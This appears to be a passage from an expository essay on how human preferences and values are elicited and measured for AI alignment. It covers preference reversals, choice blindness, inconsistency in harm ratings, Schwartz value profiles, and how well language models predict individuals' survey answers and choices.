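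They argue that the reversals occur because the two tasks direct attention to different things. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. When choosing, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds. The students were imagining the bets, but reversals also appeared when 14 others played for money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic) found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

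One of the 14 chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. But he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, according to Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript. A researcher who repeated only the choices or only the pricing would have concluded that his preference was settled, although the two methods implied opposite preferences.

Wording can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing for the finding that people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate. The two rates are equivalent, so a preference about the outcomes should not depend on which one a person reads.

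People can explain choices they never made, so a person's explanation does not settle what she preferred. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 swapped rounds (13%), and in no more than 26% when swaps they mentioned afterwards were included. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Their explanations were as confident and detailed as those for real choices, and some participants praised features that only the face they had rejected had.

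The effect, known as choice blindness, shows that a sincere explanation can be made up. Participants may still have had a preference when they pointed, then lost track of which face it was because the choice had no consequences. Ana is less likely to forget which job she took, though she could still be wrong about why. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people rating AI outputs also failed to notice when their preferences were swapped. Reward models, which are trained to predict such ratings, learned the resulting errors, but the standard measures of their performance did not visibly change.

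### Checking ratings of AI outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks that developers could run on human ratings. The last column of the table gives an example of what each check would miss.

| Check | What the researcher does | What a failure suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats the same item later | Non-attitude | Ben, who always ticks the middle box |
| Framing | Asks the same thing in other words | Constructed preference | A slant that both wordings share |
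| Order | Swaps the order of the options | Careless answering | Someone who always picks the longer reply |
| Interpretation | Interviews raters, or compares how groups answer related items | People read the question differently | A rater who misdescribes her own reading |

They applied the time and framing checks to two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from benign to plainly harmful, with most in between, where harmfulness is disputed.

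Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main result is 20%, but an appendix gives 55% for a far larger pool of pairs at the same similarity threshold. Neither PRISM figure isolates unstable preferences. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 20%, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same reply, and different replies may deserve different scores.

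The time check used the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. Scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The study classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled view. In a typical constructed preference, a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54, and a person could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. One artefact involved a reply that merely repeated the user's question and scored 47 and 1.

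These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They assumed that nobody could have one about a greeting, so every inconsistent rating of generic content was labelled a non-attitude. They classified only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

The framing check used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, people rated the first version 15 points more harmful, so its wording probably sounded worse. But in a pair about finding weaknesses in software,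 22% of people gave widely different scores while the averages differed by only one point, so the wording didn't push people in a common direction. Some of the gaps may be ordinary inconsistency, but PluriHarms has no exact repeats to show how much people's scores vary when the wording stays the same.

Four other pairs differed in substance, and one researcher decided which prompt in each was worse. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. The study treats these ratings as signs of non-attitudes but acknowledges that some could reflect unusual values.

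Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the conclusions developers draw from ratings. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the spread of her scores within the theme by the spread expected in random batches of her scores. A ratio near 1 means that her scores on one theme were no more alike than her scores on unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, and nothing in their demographics or psychology usefully predicted who would be inconsistent. However, the more consistent half rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did.

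The paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the judgment for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which is probably the source of the 18.6% figure.

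Changing one verdict in nine would still matter to a developer, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. A careful rater might give 10 to a mild question about weapons and 90 to a dangerous one, which produces a wide spread within that theme. Because the prompts differ in harm by design, the ratio may partly penalise people for telling them apart. Dropping such raters would then make the data stricter by removing a more permissive set of opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would improve a model trained on the ratings.

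### Someone who picks A three times in four

A defender of the random-utility model could say that it already handles answers that vary with context. If a person picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A. In the Bradley-Terry model, 75% corresponds to a utility difference of 1.1, which a researcher can use like any other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this view is often right for constructed preferences, and that training a model on such answers can be defensible.

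The 75% indicates a weak preference if it depends on the jobs themselves. Suppose Ana picks the library three times in four, whichever job comes first and however the question is worded, and picks it less often as the logistics firm raises its pay. She has reasons to choose either job, and on some days the money matters more to her.

Now suppose that Ben always picks the first job on the page, and the survey lists the library first in three-quarters of its questions. He also picks the library 75% of the time, so the model again returns 1.1. But if the survey reversed its lists, his figure would fall to 25%, and changing the pay would not affect it. The 1.1 reflects the order of the options, and Ben has shown no preference between the jobs. Similarly, a patient might accept a treatment whenever the question mentions survival and refuse it whenever the question mentions mortality, so her rate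 of acceptance depends on how often the researcher uses each wording. Unlike Ben, she is responding to something she cares about, but she has no ranking that holds under both descriptions.

A 75% choice rate can also understate how much a person cares about the outcome. Jenke and King describe probability matching, in which someone who thinks A has a 75% chance of being the better option picks it 75% of the time. She may still care a great deal about getting the better option. A model that fits a utility difference of 1.1 to her answers represents her uncertainty as a lack of concern.

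Repeating a question a few times often won't reveal which of these accounts is true. In an evenly divided public, 65% of people might give the same answer on any two occasions, like Converse's 13 in 20. This could be because 30% hold firm views and the rest answer at random, or because everybody has a weak leaning and picks their favoured side 77% of the time. If each answer is independent of the last, these two publics produce identical data over three surveys, the number Converse had. After ten surveys, about 30% of the first public would never have switched sides, compared with 8% of the second. Varying the questions is usually easier. A weak preference should stay about the same when irrelevant features change, and shift when relevant ones do.

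### What a constructed preference can still show

The gambler who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot had no settled ranking of the two. His answers still show that he wanted both a good chance of winning and a large prize, though he had no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If Ana rates parenthood 8 after thinking about her mother and 4 after thinking about her painting, averaging the ratings to 6 discards the most useful information, which is that family and free time both affect how she sees parenthood. A researcher can learn this only by recording what came before each answer.

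Unstable answers can also put limits on a trade-off. Suppose that under every wording Ana picks the library when the logistics job pays €9,200 more, and picks the logistics job when it pays €18,400 more. In between, her choice depends on the wording. That puts her rate for the logistics job's 460 extra hours between €20 and €40 an hour. An estimate of exactly €30 would be more precise than her preferences are.

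Showing people their conflicting answers may help them decide what they think. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing how an experimenter could exploit the reversal to take their points repeatedly, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The revised answers may be better considered, but the students gave them under pressure from an experimenter who plainly wanted consistency.

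A person's answers can depend on things unrelated to what she cares about, such as an option's place on the page, and may never reflect some of what she does care about. The political scientist Zaller modelled survey responses as samples of the considerations on people's minds, but later wrote that this work understated the force of opinions that citizens may be unable to articulate when surveyed. If Ana gives three different ratings of parenthood in a month, she may have no view of it, or a strong feeling that she can't yet put into words or numbers.

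## Which kinds of value the data can capture

Suppose Ana's preference for the library job is settled, unlike her ratings of parenthood. A researcher can then easily predict her choice, but still doesn't know which of her values, if any, explains it.

### One ranking, several reasons

Four other respondents also rank the library job first:

- Tom likes quiet rooms.
- Carla has worked in libraries since she was nineteen and has never looked for anything else.
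- Dev finds logistics more interesting, but his parents think it is beneath the family.
- Elif believes that people who can't afford books should be able to borrow them.

These rankings come from a taste, a habit, social pressure and a conviction, but a model fitted to them would treat all four people alike. It would mispredict their choices once circumstances changed. Tom would want to leave if the library opened a noisy café, and Elif would want to leave if it started charging for loans. Dev would leave as soon as his parents changed their minds.

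*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes it a central objection to representing values as preferences that a preference ordering leaves out people's reasons. The ordering records what someone ranks above what, so it would omit, for example, that she looks after her health so that she can be there for her children. If someone puts career ahead of relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. This problem differs from the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised about inferring values from conduct, because it arises even when everyone chooses sensibly and the researcher knows it.

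A survey could separate Tom from Elif by including a library with a café and a library that charges for loans. But Edelman and colleagues argue that an ordering could capture people's reasons only if it covered an impractically large number of options. The researcher would also have to know which options to include. To find out whether someone values integrity, one might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure, but only a researcher who already has a concept of integrity would think of those questions. So the objection is strong against the orderings that real surveys produce, but weaker against an ordering of every conceivable option.

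Some differences would still not show up in any choice between jobs. Tom would not mind becoming indifferent to noise, but Elif would be dismayed at the thought of no longer caring whether poor people can borrow books.

### Corrected and second-order preferences

A preference theorist can explain this last difference in terms of preferences. Elif prefers to keep her preference, and Tom doesn't mind whether he keeps his. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a second-order preference. It comes close to the endorsement that the definition of a value requires.

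Other theorists correct errors in first-order preferences. Some count only "laundered" preferences, those a person would have with full information and without bias. Some welfare economists set aside choices people make under conditions such as addiction. On either approach, Ana's midnight scrolling would no longer count as evidence of what is good for her.

Edelman and colleagues answer that each correction brings in a theory of value from outside the data. Somebody has to decide what full information includes and which conditions disqualify a choice. In Dev's case, a researcher could treat his parents' influence as pressure and remove it, or treat it as loyalty to his family and keep it, and his rankings don't show which is right. Second-order preferences don't avoid this problem, since Dev may also wish he wanted the library job, because that would please his parents too. *Constructive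 Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that people have preferences at several levels of abstraction and over several time horizons, and that it is unclear which level should have authority when they conflict.

This reply works against anyone who thinks that preferences can do without a theory of value. It is weaker against a theorist who admits to having one and still uses preferences as evidence. Her theory might be that a value is whatever a person would stand by after learning where it came from. She could then ask Dev about his parents and see what he says.

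### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues would rather build the theory into the way a system stores values. They propose "thick models of value", structured accounts that limit what can count as a value and record the reasons for it and its links to other values. The models leave open which values anyone should hold, much as a grammar leaves open what people say. The name comes from a philosophical distinction between thin concepts such as "good" and thick ones such as "courageous", which both describe and praise.

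On this view, asking people to write down their values is not enough. Someone who writes "family values" may be signalling a political allegiance or summarising a considered position on child welfare, and plain text doesn't distinguish the two. Moral Graph Elicitation, one of the few working examples of a thick model, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases. In one case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for help. If participants ranked possible replies, they would probably divide along familiar lines, and if they stated principles, many would offer slogans. Participants instead describe what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive. These criteria count as values unless they are merely a means to something else.

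Such an interview would probably keep Ana's time for painting and drop the extra €9,200, because she wants money for what it buys. But the rule about means is a substantive claim about what counts as a value, and a miser who loves money for its own sake would have to persuade the interviewer that it belongs on the list.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. They show what a list of rankings leaves out, but they haven't yet shown that a thick model would serve Ana better than a set of fitted weights and a few good follow-up questions.

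### Tastes, trade-offs and broad priorities

The data a researcher needs depend on what she is looking for. Tastes are the easiest to recover. Tom's liking for quiet isn't a value in the sense used here, because he wouldn't mind losing it. But it explains many of his choices, and repeated choices between similar options reveal it well. Villiger notes that predicting which of two films someone will prefer is fairly easy. Predicting whether she would rather see a film or a play is harder, and predicting whether she would rather see a film or clean the bathroom is probably harder still, because there are fewer records of people choosing between such different things.

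Estimating a trade-off rate, such as Ana's €30 for an hour of her time, requires choices in which the researcher varies the amounts. The rate applies only over the range tested and may be quite different for her sixtieth working hour than for her fortieth.

Researchers usually measure broad priorities with a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the theory, which arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The 19 values fall into four groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement (which includes achievement and power) and self-transcendence (which includes concern for other people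 and for nature).

The questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them from 1 to 6. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) explains that the score for each value is the average of its three ratings minus the respondent's average over all 57. If Ana's overall average is 4.2, and she gives 5, 5 and 6 to the descriptions for one kind of self-direction and 3 to each description for tradition, she scores +1.1 for that kind of self-direction and −1.2 for tradition. Subtracting her own average corrects for people who give high or low ratings to everything, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. If Ben rated every description one point lower than Ana, he would have exactly the same profile, whether he tends to give lower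 ratings or cares less about everything.

A profile like this gives little guidance about any particular situation, though it is meant to apply across situations. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues gave a shorter Schwartz questionnaire to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and had them rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. When two values had different ranks in a situation, the person's questionnaire answers predicted the order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from the language model that translated people's own lists into Schwartz's terms. But priorities also varied by topic. On average, people gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, and much less in questions about personal life choices.

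Poole and Jahanbakhsh allow for some of this variation by choosing two values for each request, based on how relevant they are to it and how high they rank in the user's profile. Giving a model these two values brought its advice closer to the profile than giving it all 19 scores did. The test measured whether the advice expressed the profile's priorities, not whether the user would agree with it.

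### Convictions that refuse a price

Ana would not work for a company that makes landmines, whatever it paid. Psychologists call such commitments protected values because their holders refuse to trade them against other goods. Choice data can show that she turned down offers of €50,000, €100,000 and €1 million, but she would have made the same choices if her price were €2 million.

The standard model handles this badly. Because Ana never accepts, the model needs a penalty on large weights to keep hers finite, and it then implies a salary at which she would probably accept. That figure may misdescribe her, and it may offend her if she sees it.

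It is better to ask someone whether any sum would persuade her to take a job in a landmine factory, and why. "No amount" may still be a hasty answer, and it doesn't show what she refuses to trade. She may want there to be fewer landmines, or she may refuse to have any part in making them. A researcher could ask whether she would take the job if that were the only way to get the factory converted to making tractors. If she says yes, she cares mainly about the outcome and is willing to take part to achieve it.

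Reasons also matter for how other people should respond to a conviction. Edelman and colleagues point out that if one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste. But each group can answer the other's arguments, which are about finding the truth or protecting people's dignity.

### Options on a par

Ana has a second offer, to teach art to children. She knows both the school and the library well. She doesn't think either job is better, or that they are equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a way to check this, called the small-improvement test. If the jobs were equal, an extra €200 a year at the library should make the library better than the school. Ana says it doesn't, so the jobs are not equal.

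Villiger adopts the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that the two jobs are on a par, meaning that they can be compared and matter to about the same degree but offer different kinds of value. Other philosophers think that such options can't be compared, or that "better" is too vague a word to rank them by. A minority hold that one option is always better and the chooser doesn't know which. Wang argues against the minority view with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. The student would apparently still be torn if he knew exactly how much he could do for each.

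A survey that makes Ana pick one job can't record parity, because her answers will look like either preference or indifference. Villiger describes two ways this can happen. She may commit herself to teaching by deciding to be someone who helps children to draw, and from then on pick teaching every time, as if she had always preferred it. Or she may drift, picking teaching today and the library next week, as if she were indifferent.

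In practice, the small-improvement test doesn't let choice data distinguish parity from indifference. Suppose Ana is indifferent and the extra €200 is worth 0.04 on the utility scale used earlier. She would then pick the better-paid library 51% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% takes around 10,000 answers. The effect of a larger raise would be easier to detect. But if €3,000 usually matters to Ana and makes no difference here, the explanation could be parity, or it could be that she has stopped reading the pay figures.

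A "no preference" button helps, since someone who found the jobs equal should stop pressing it once one of them pays more. If Ana keeps pressing it, she may regard the jobs as on a par or be unsure which is better. The researcher then has to ask whether anything Ana could learn would settle the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list mathematical formats that can leave some pairs of options unranked, for example by giving each option a range of utilities, but forced choices don't show which pairs should be left unranked.

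### Values people do not yet live by

Ana thinks that old friends matter, but she hasn't phoned one since the spring. Her conduct suggests that friendship has little weight for her, while her answers suggest that it has a lot, and neither is enough to show what she values. If she is ashamed of the gap and has reasons to close it, friendship is probably a value she fails to live by. If she mentions friendship only when asked, it may be a value she thinks she ought to claim.

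Questionnaires can blur this distinction. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) told participants to answer the Schwartz questionnaire as the people they were, rather than the people they wanted to be. One participant rated herself 5 out of 6 on caring for nature, while a language model that had read her conversations gave her a 2. She thought the difference was fair, because she cared a lot about nature but did little for it. Either score would have been defensible under the instruction she had received.

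A value that someone is still trying to acquire is harder to record. Ben has started going to string quartets because he suspects there is something in them he can't yet hear. On most evenings he would rather listen to pop, and he can't say much about what is good in a quartet, since that is what he hopes to learn. His choices suggest only a weak taste for chamber music, and an interview today would add little. Only repeated interviews could show whether he is coming to care about it, and why. Current training methods leave no room for a case like Ben's because they treat people's preferences as static, which Smart and colleagues list among the recognised problems with these methods.

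| Kind | Example | Data that suit it | What choices alone miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Tom likes quiet | Repeated choices between similar options | Little, until the options change |
| Trade-off rate | Ana's €30 an hour | Choices with varied amounts | Why she holds that rate |
| Broad priority | Self-direction over tradition | Value questionnaire, plus concrete cases | How the priority applies in each case |
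| Protected value | No work on landmines | Questions about price, with reasons | Whether there is a price at all |
| Parity | Library or art teaching | A "no preference" answer, then an interview | The difference from preference or indifference |
| Value not lived by | Ana's old friends | Conduct and self-testimony together | That she holds the value |
| Value being acquired | Ben and string quartets | Interviews over months or years | What he is aiming at |

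### Asking people for their reasons

In most rows of the table, the researcher has to ask people to explain themselves. Their explanations can also show that a preference has little to do with values. Yao and colleagues selected conversations about values or controversial topics, where values seem most likely to matter, from PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. A language model then sorted the reasons people gave in their written comments, with more than one reason allowed per comment. People said that a reply fitted their values in only 11.4% of the comments. They mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%.

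Yao and colleagues divided the pairs into quarters by how much the values expressed in the two replies differed. From the closest quarter to the furthest, people mentioned values in 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% of comments. The share did not rise steadily with the difference, as one might expect it to if values were driving these preferences. The overall figure of 11.4% probably underestimates how much values matter, since someone may call a reply helpful partly because it takes her side. Still, a developer who treats these preferences as a record of people's values would mostly learn what people find useful.

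People can also reach the same answer from different values. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore stressed accuracy, and the one from China stressed public safety and social order. They would presumably disagree about whether to hold a company responsible for a true story that caused a panic.

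Yao and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to rank their values explicitly. Participants in their study ranked the values relevant to a question and then wrote an answer guided by the ranking. A language model classified 95.3% of the answers as consistent with the stated values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it still classified 84.5% as consistent. So the answers usually reflected the values people had listed, but were much weaker evidence of which value came first.

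### Written motivations in an energy survey

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) prioritizes the reasons people give over the choices they make when the two point to different values. It relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced someone's deliberation, it should therefore appear in her account of the decision.

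They tested this on a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving it to residents. At least one motivation was given by 876 participants. Annotators had marked the values in each motivation, and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

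The method based on choices alone uses the same table for everyone, showing which values bear on which policies. It scores each value by adding up the points a participant gave to the policies that value bears on. The combined method adjusts the table for each person. If a participant supports a policy and mentions only self-determination, but her choices so far rank leadership above self-determination, the program stops counting that policy towards leadership for her.

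Two judges then read participants' choices and motivations and said which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the judges agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as well as the method based on choices alone. The method based on motivations alone did almost as well as the combined method.

The choices-only method was a weak baseline, however. The initial table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so it came first or tied for first for every participant, whatever she chose. Someone who gave all 100 points to leaving things to residents would have scored equally on all five values, including leadership, which is about someone taking charge. The judges also agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they both made. They too had read the motivations, so the result mainly shows that a program that uses written reasons reaches conclusions similar to those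 of people who do the same. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

The readers' disagreement is a general problem for testimony. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans judge which of Schwartz's values social media posts expressed, with a median of six people per post. Agreement was low. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for equality, but they differed widely on whether it expressed humility. The researchers then adjusted a model to each rater using a few of that person's judgements, and its predictions agreed with the person better than other people's ratings did. A program that labels the values in Ana's testimony needs a similar adjustment, but to what Ana means by her words rather than to how a reader interprets them.

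### Values inferred from conversation

Yun and colleagues did ask the participants. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties and recruited through the researchers' networks, chatted for about a month with Day, a companion built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics such as work, friends and games. Day's instructions didn't mention values. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire on their behalf.

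The model's scores correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58. The model matched the participants' ratings exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, compared with 17% and at most 50% for random ratings. So the chats contained information about people's priorities, though much less than the questionnaire did.

Participants also saw the two profiles as unlabelled charts and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart from their own questionnaire, though some may have recognised their earlier answers. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one realised she had misread some questions, and another said Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale.

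Many of the model's errors came from what people hadn't talked about. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, and the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another had talked about meditation, which he connected with nature. He rated caring for nature 6, and the model gave that a 2 as well. People talk to a friendly chatbot about what is on their minds, which often leaves out things they value but aren't worried about. For example, Ana might chat for a month about a difficult colleague without mentioning that she loves her mother.

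### How far people know their own values

Relying on testimony makes sense only if people know something about themselves that an observer doesn't. For trade-offs, there is good evidence that they do. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson et al., 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in all. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between an individual's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

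About half of the people choosing homes had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and earned money for guessing that person's weights correctly. They were less accurate than the person who had made the choices, so people weren't just inferring their weights from their own choices. The people who made the choices were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes than about their weights, for instance whether they had considered every attribute or used a shortcut.

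Parents choosing between schools did less well in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. Applying the weights they reported would have changed 16.4% of 2,828 choices, which the study treats as a worrying amount. The reported weights still gave the same answer as the fitted ones about five times in six.

These studies concern what people weigh, but people can know what they weigh and still be wrong about why. Dev may know that he puts the library first and sincerely but mistakenly say it's because he loves books. The participants who explained why they chose a photograph they had actually rejected were also sincere. A friend who has watched Dev with his parents may understand his reasons better than he does.

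Dev has a stronger claim to authority about what he endorses. If he learns how much his parents have influenced him and still stands by his choice out of loyalty to them, his doing so is part of what makes family loyalty one of his values, and not only a report of a fact that an observer might know better. The same is true of Ana's commitment to teaching, because she had no preference for anyone to discover before she made it. This authority has limits, because people can deceive themselves or say what sounds good. But a value gives a person reasons in many choices, so a claim to have one can be checked. If Elif says she cares about access to books but is indifferent when the town closes a library branch in a poor district, her word shouldn't settle whether she holds that value.

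Showing people a model's account of their values can also weaken their authority over those values. When the man who had rated national security 5 read the model's explanation for predicting a 2, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues regard his response as a clear case of trusting a machine too readily. If he then retook the questionnaire and rated security 2, the model's prediction would look correct, even though reading the explanation might have changed his answer.

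## How well models predict an individual

The researchers who inferred people's values from a month of chats compared their model with random ratings, which is a low standard because many questions have an answer that most people give. If nine adults in ten would rather be healthy than rich, a program that always gives the popular answer will probably be right about any given adult without any information about them.

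### A floor and a ceiling

An accuracy figure should be compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a program gets by giving everybody the most common answer to each question. People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers usually set the ceiling at test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. If Ana repeats only 80% of her answers after two weeks, we shouldn't expect a model to match 95% of them.

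A model can exceed the ceiling set by retest agreement. Suppose Ana picks the library 70% of the time. Two of her answers will match 58% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but a model that always predicts the library will be right 70% of the time. Retest agreement is therefore a rough measure of how noisy the answers are, and a model that reaches it may still have room to improve.

The right baseline for judging a model depends on how the researcher scores predictions. If only exact matches count, the best single guess for everyone is the most common answer. Many studies instead give partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 83%. A guess near the middle of the scale can't be far off by this measure, so predicting the average answer for everyone scores well.

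### Predicting answers from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues provide both a lower and an upper benchmark for accuracy. They tested their simulations on 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, and dropped questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions. The November 2026 version of the study ran its simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table's last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures.

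| What the model had | Answers matched | Share of the ceiling | Share of the distance from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, after fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

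With both the interview and the surveys, the simulations scored 72.8, which is 92% of the 79.5 that participants scored for agreement with themselves. A program that knows nothing about any participant scores 59.3, or 75% on the same measure. The simulations therefore covered 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that program's score and the participants' own, or 67%. The 2024 version of the study reported that simulations were 85% as accurate as participants' own repeated answers, and later papers still quote that figure, which was calculated without subtracting a baseline score.

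Even 67% accuracy is a large gain, and almost none of it came from demographic facts. Using a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves didn't help either, with accuracy at 59.7%. But the interviews didn't need to be so long. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Some of the gain came from finding answers already given in the interviews. The researchers estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the test questions, and a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Such inferences count in the model's favor, but this one is about the person's job rather than her values.

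The simulations picked up something particular to each person. Park and colleagues compared them with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations given only demographic facts matched the generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time.

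The fine-tuned model in the table, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 69.0% with the same material before fine-tuning. It was then trained on other participants' answers to the test questions, which a simulation couldn't do for a new question. When fine-tuned with demographic facts alone, the model scored only 62.2%, so even with that training it needed the interviews and surveys to predict well.

Hours of interviews and surveys didn't help the simulations predict choices in economic games, where participants decided how much real money to keep, share or contribute to a common pot. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have produced an error of 0.28, slightly below the simulations' 0.29. People's own repeated choices were closer than that, so erratic choosing doesn't explain the result. Park and colleagues found that the simulations' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money.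 They suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

### Choosing between life stories

The life-stories study by Abdel Haq and colleagues mainly tests what a model can predict without any information about the person. Respondents compared pairs of life stories, answering "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" each time. The pairs came from 28 template stories, each describing a whole life in three to five paragraphs, including work, friendships and the cause of death. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions before the human results were public, so it couldn't have memorised those results.

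Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a random respondent's choice about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. The model thus predicted a respondent's choice better than another respondent's choice did. This could be because respondents sometimes answer carelessly, or because they want different things.

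Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these explanations by assuming that people answer either from a true preference or at random. Suppose 30% of answers are random. When the same person sees a pair twice, both answers come from their true preference 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and always match. In the other 51%, at least one answer is random, so the answers match half the time. The expected match rate is therefore 74.5%, close to the 74% they observed. Carelessness may not explain all of the 30%, since someone who finds two lives almost equally good would also switch between them.

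If everyone truly preferred the same life in each pair, strangers would match about 74% of the time too. They matched only 61% of the time, so some of them must really disagree. The researchers estimate that on average 80% of people prefer one life and 20% prefer the other.

We can use these estimates to calculate how much knowing a person's own preference would improve predictions. People pick the life they prefer 85% of the time, which is the 70% of answers that are genuine plus half of the 30% that are random. A program that always chose the majority's favourite would match 85% of answers from people in the majority and 15% from people in the minority, or 71% overall. A program given each respondent's own preference would match 85%.

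GPT-5.4's 68% accuracy is close to the 71% for a program given only the majority's preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preferred life in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and in 92% after reasoning. The margins of error are wide enough that the true figures could be below 70% or as high as 100%.

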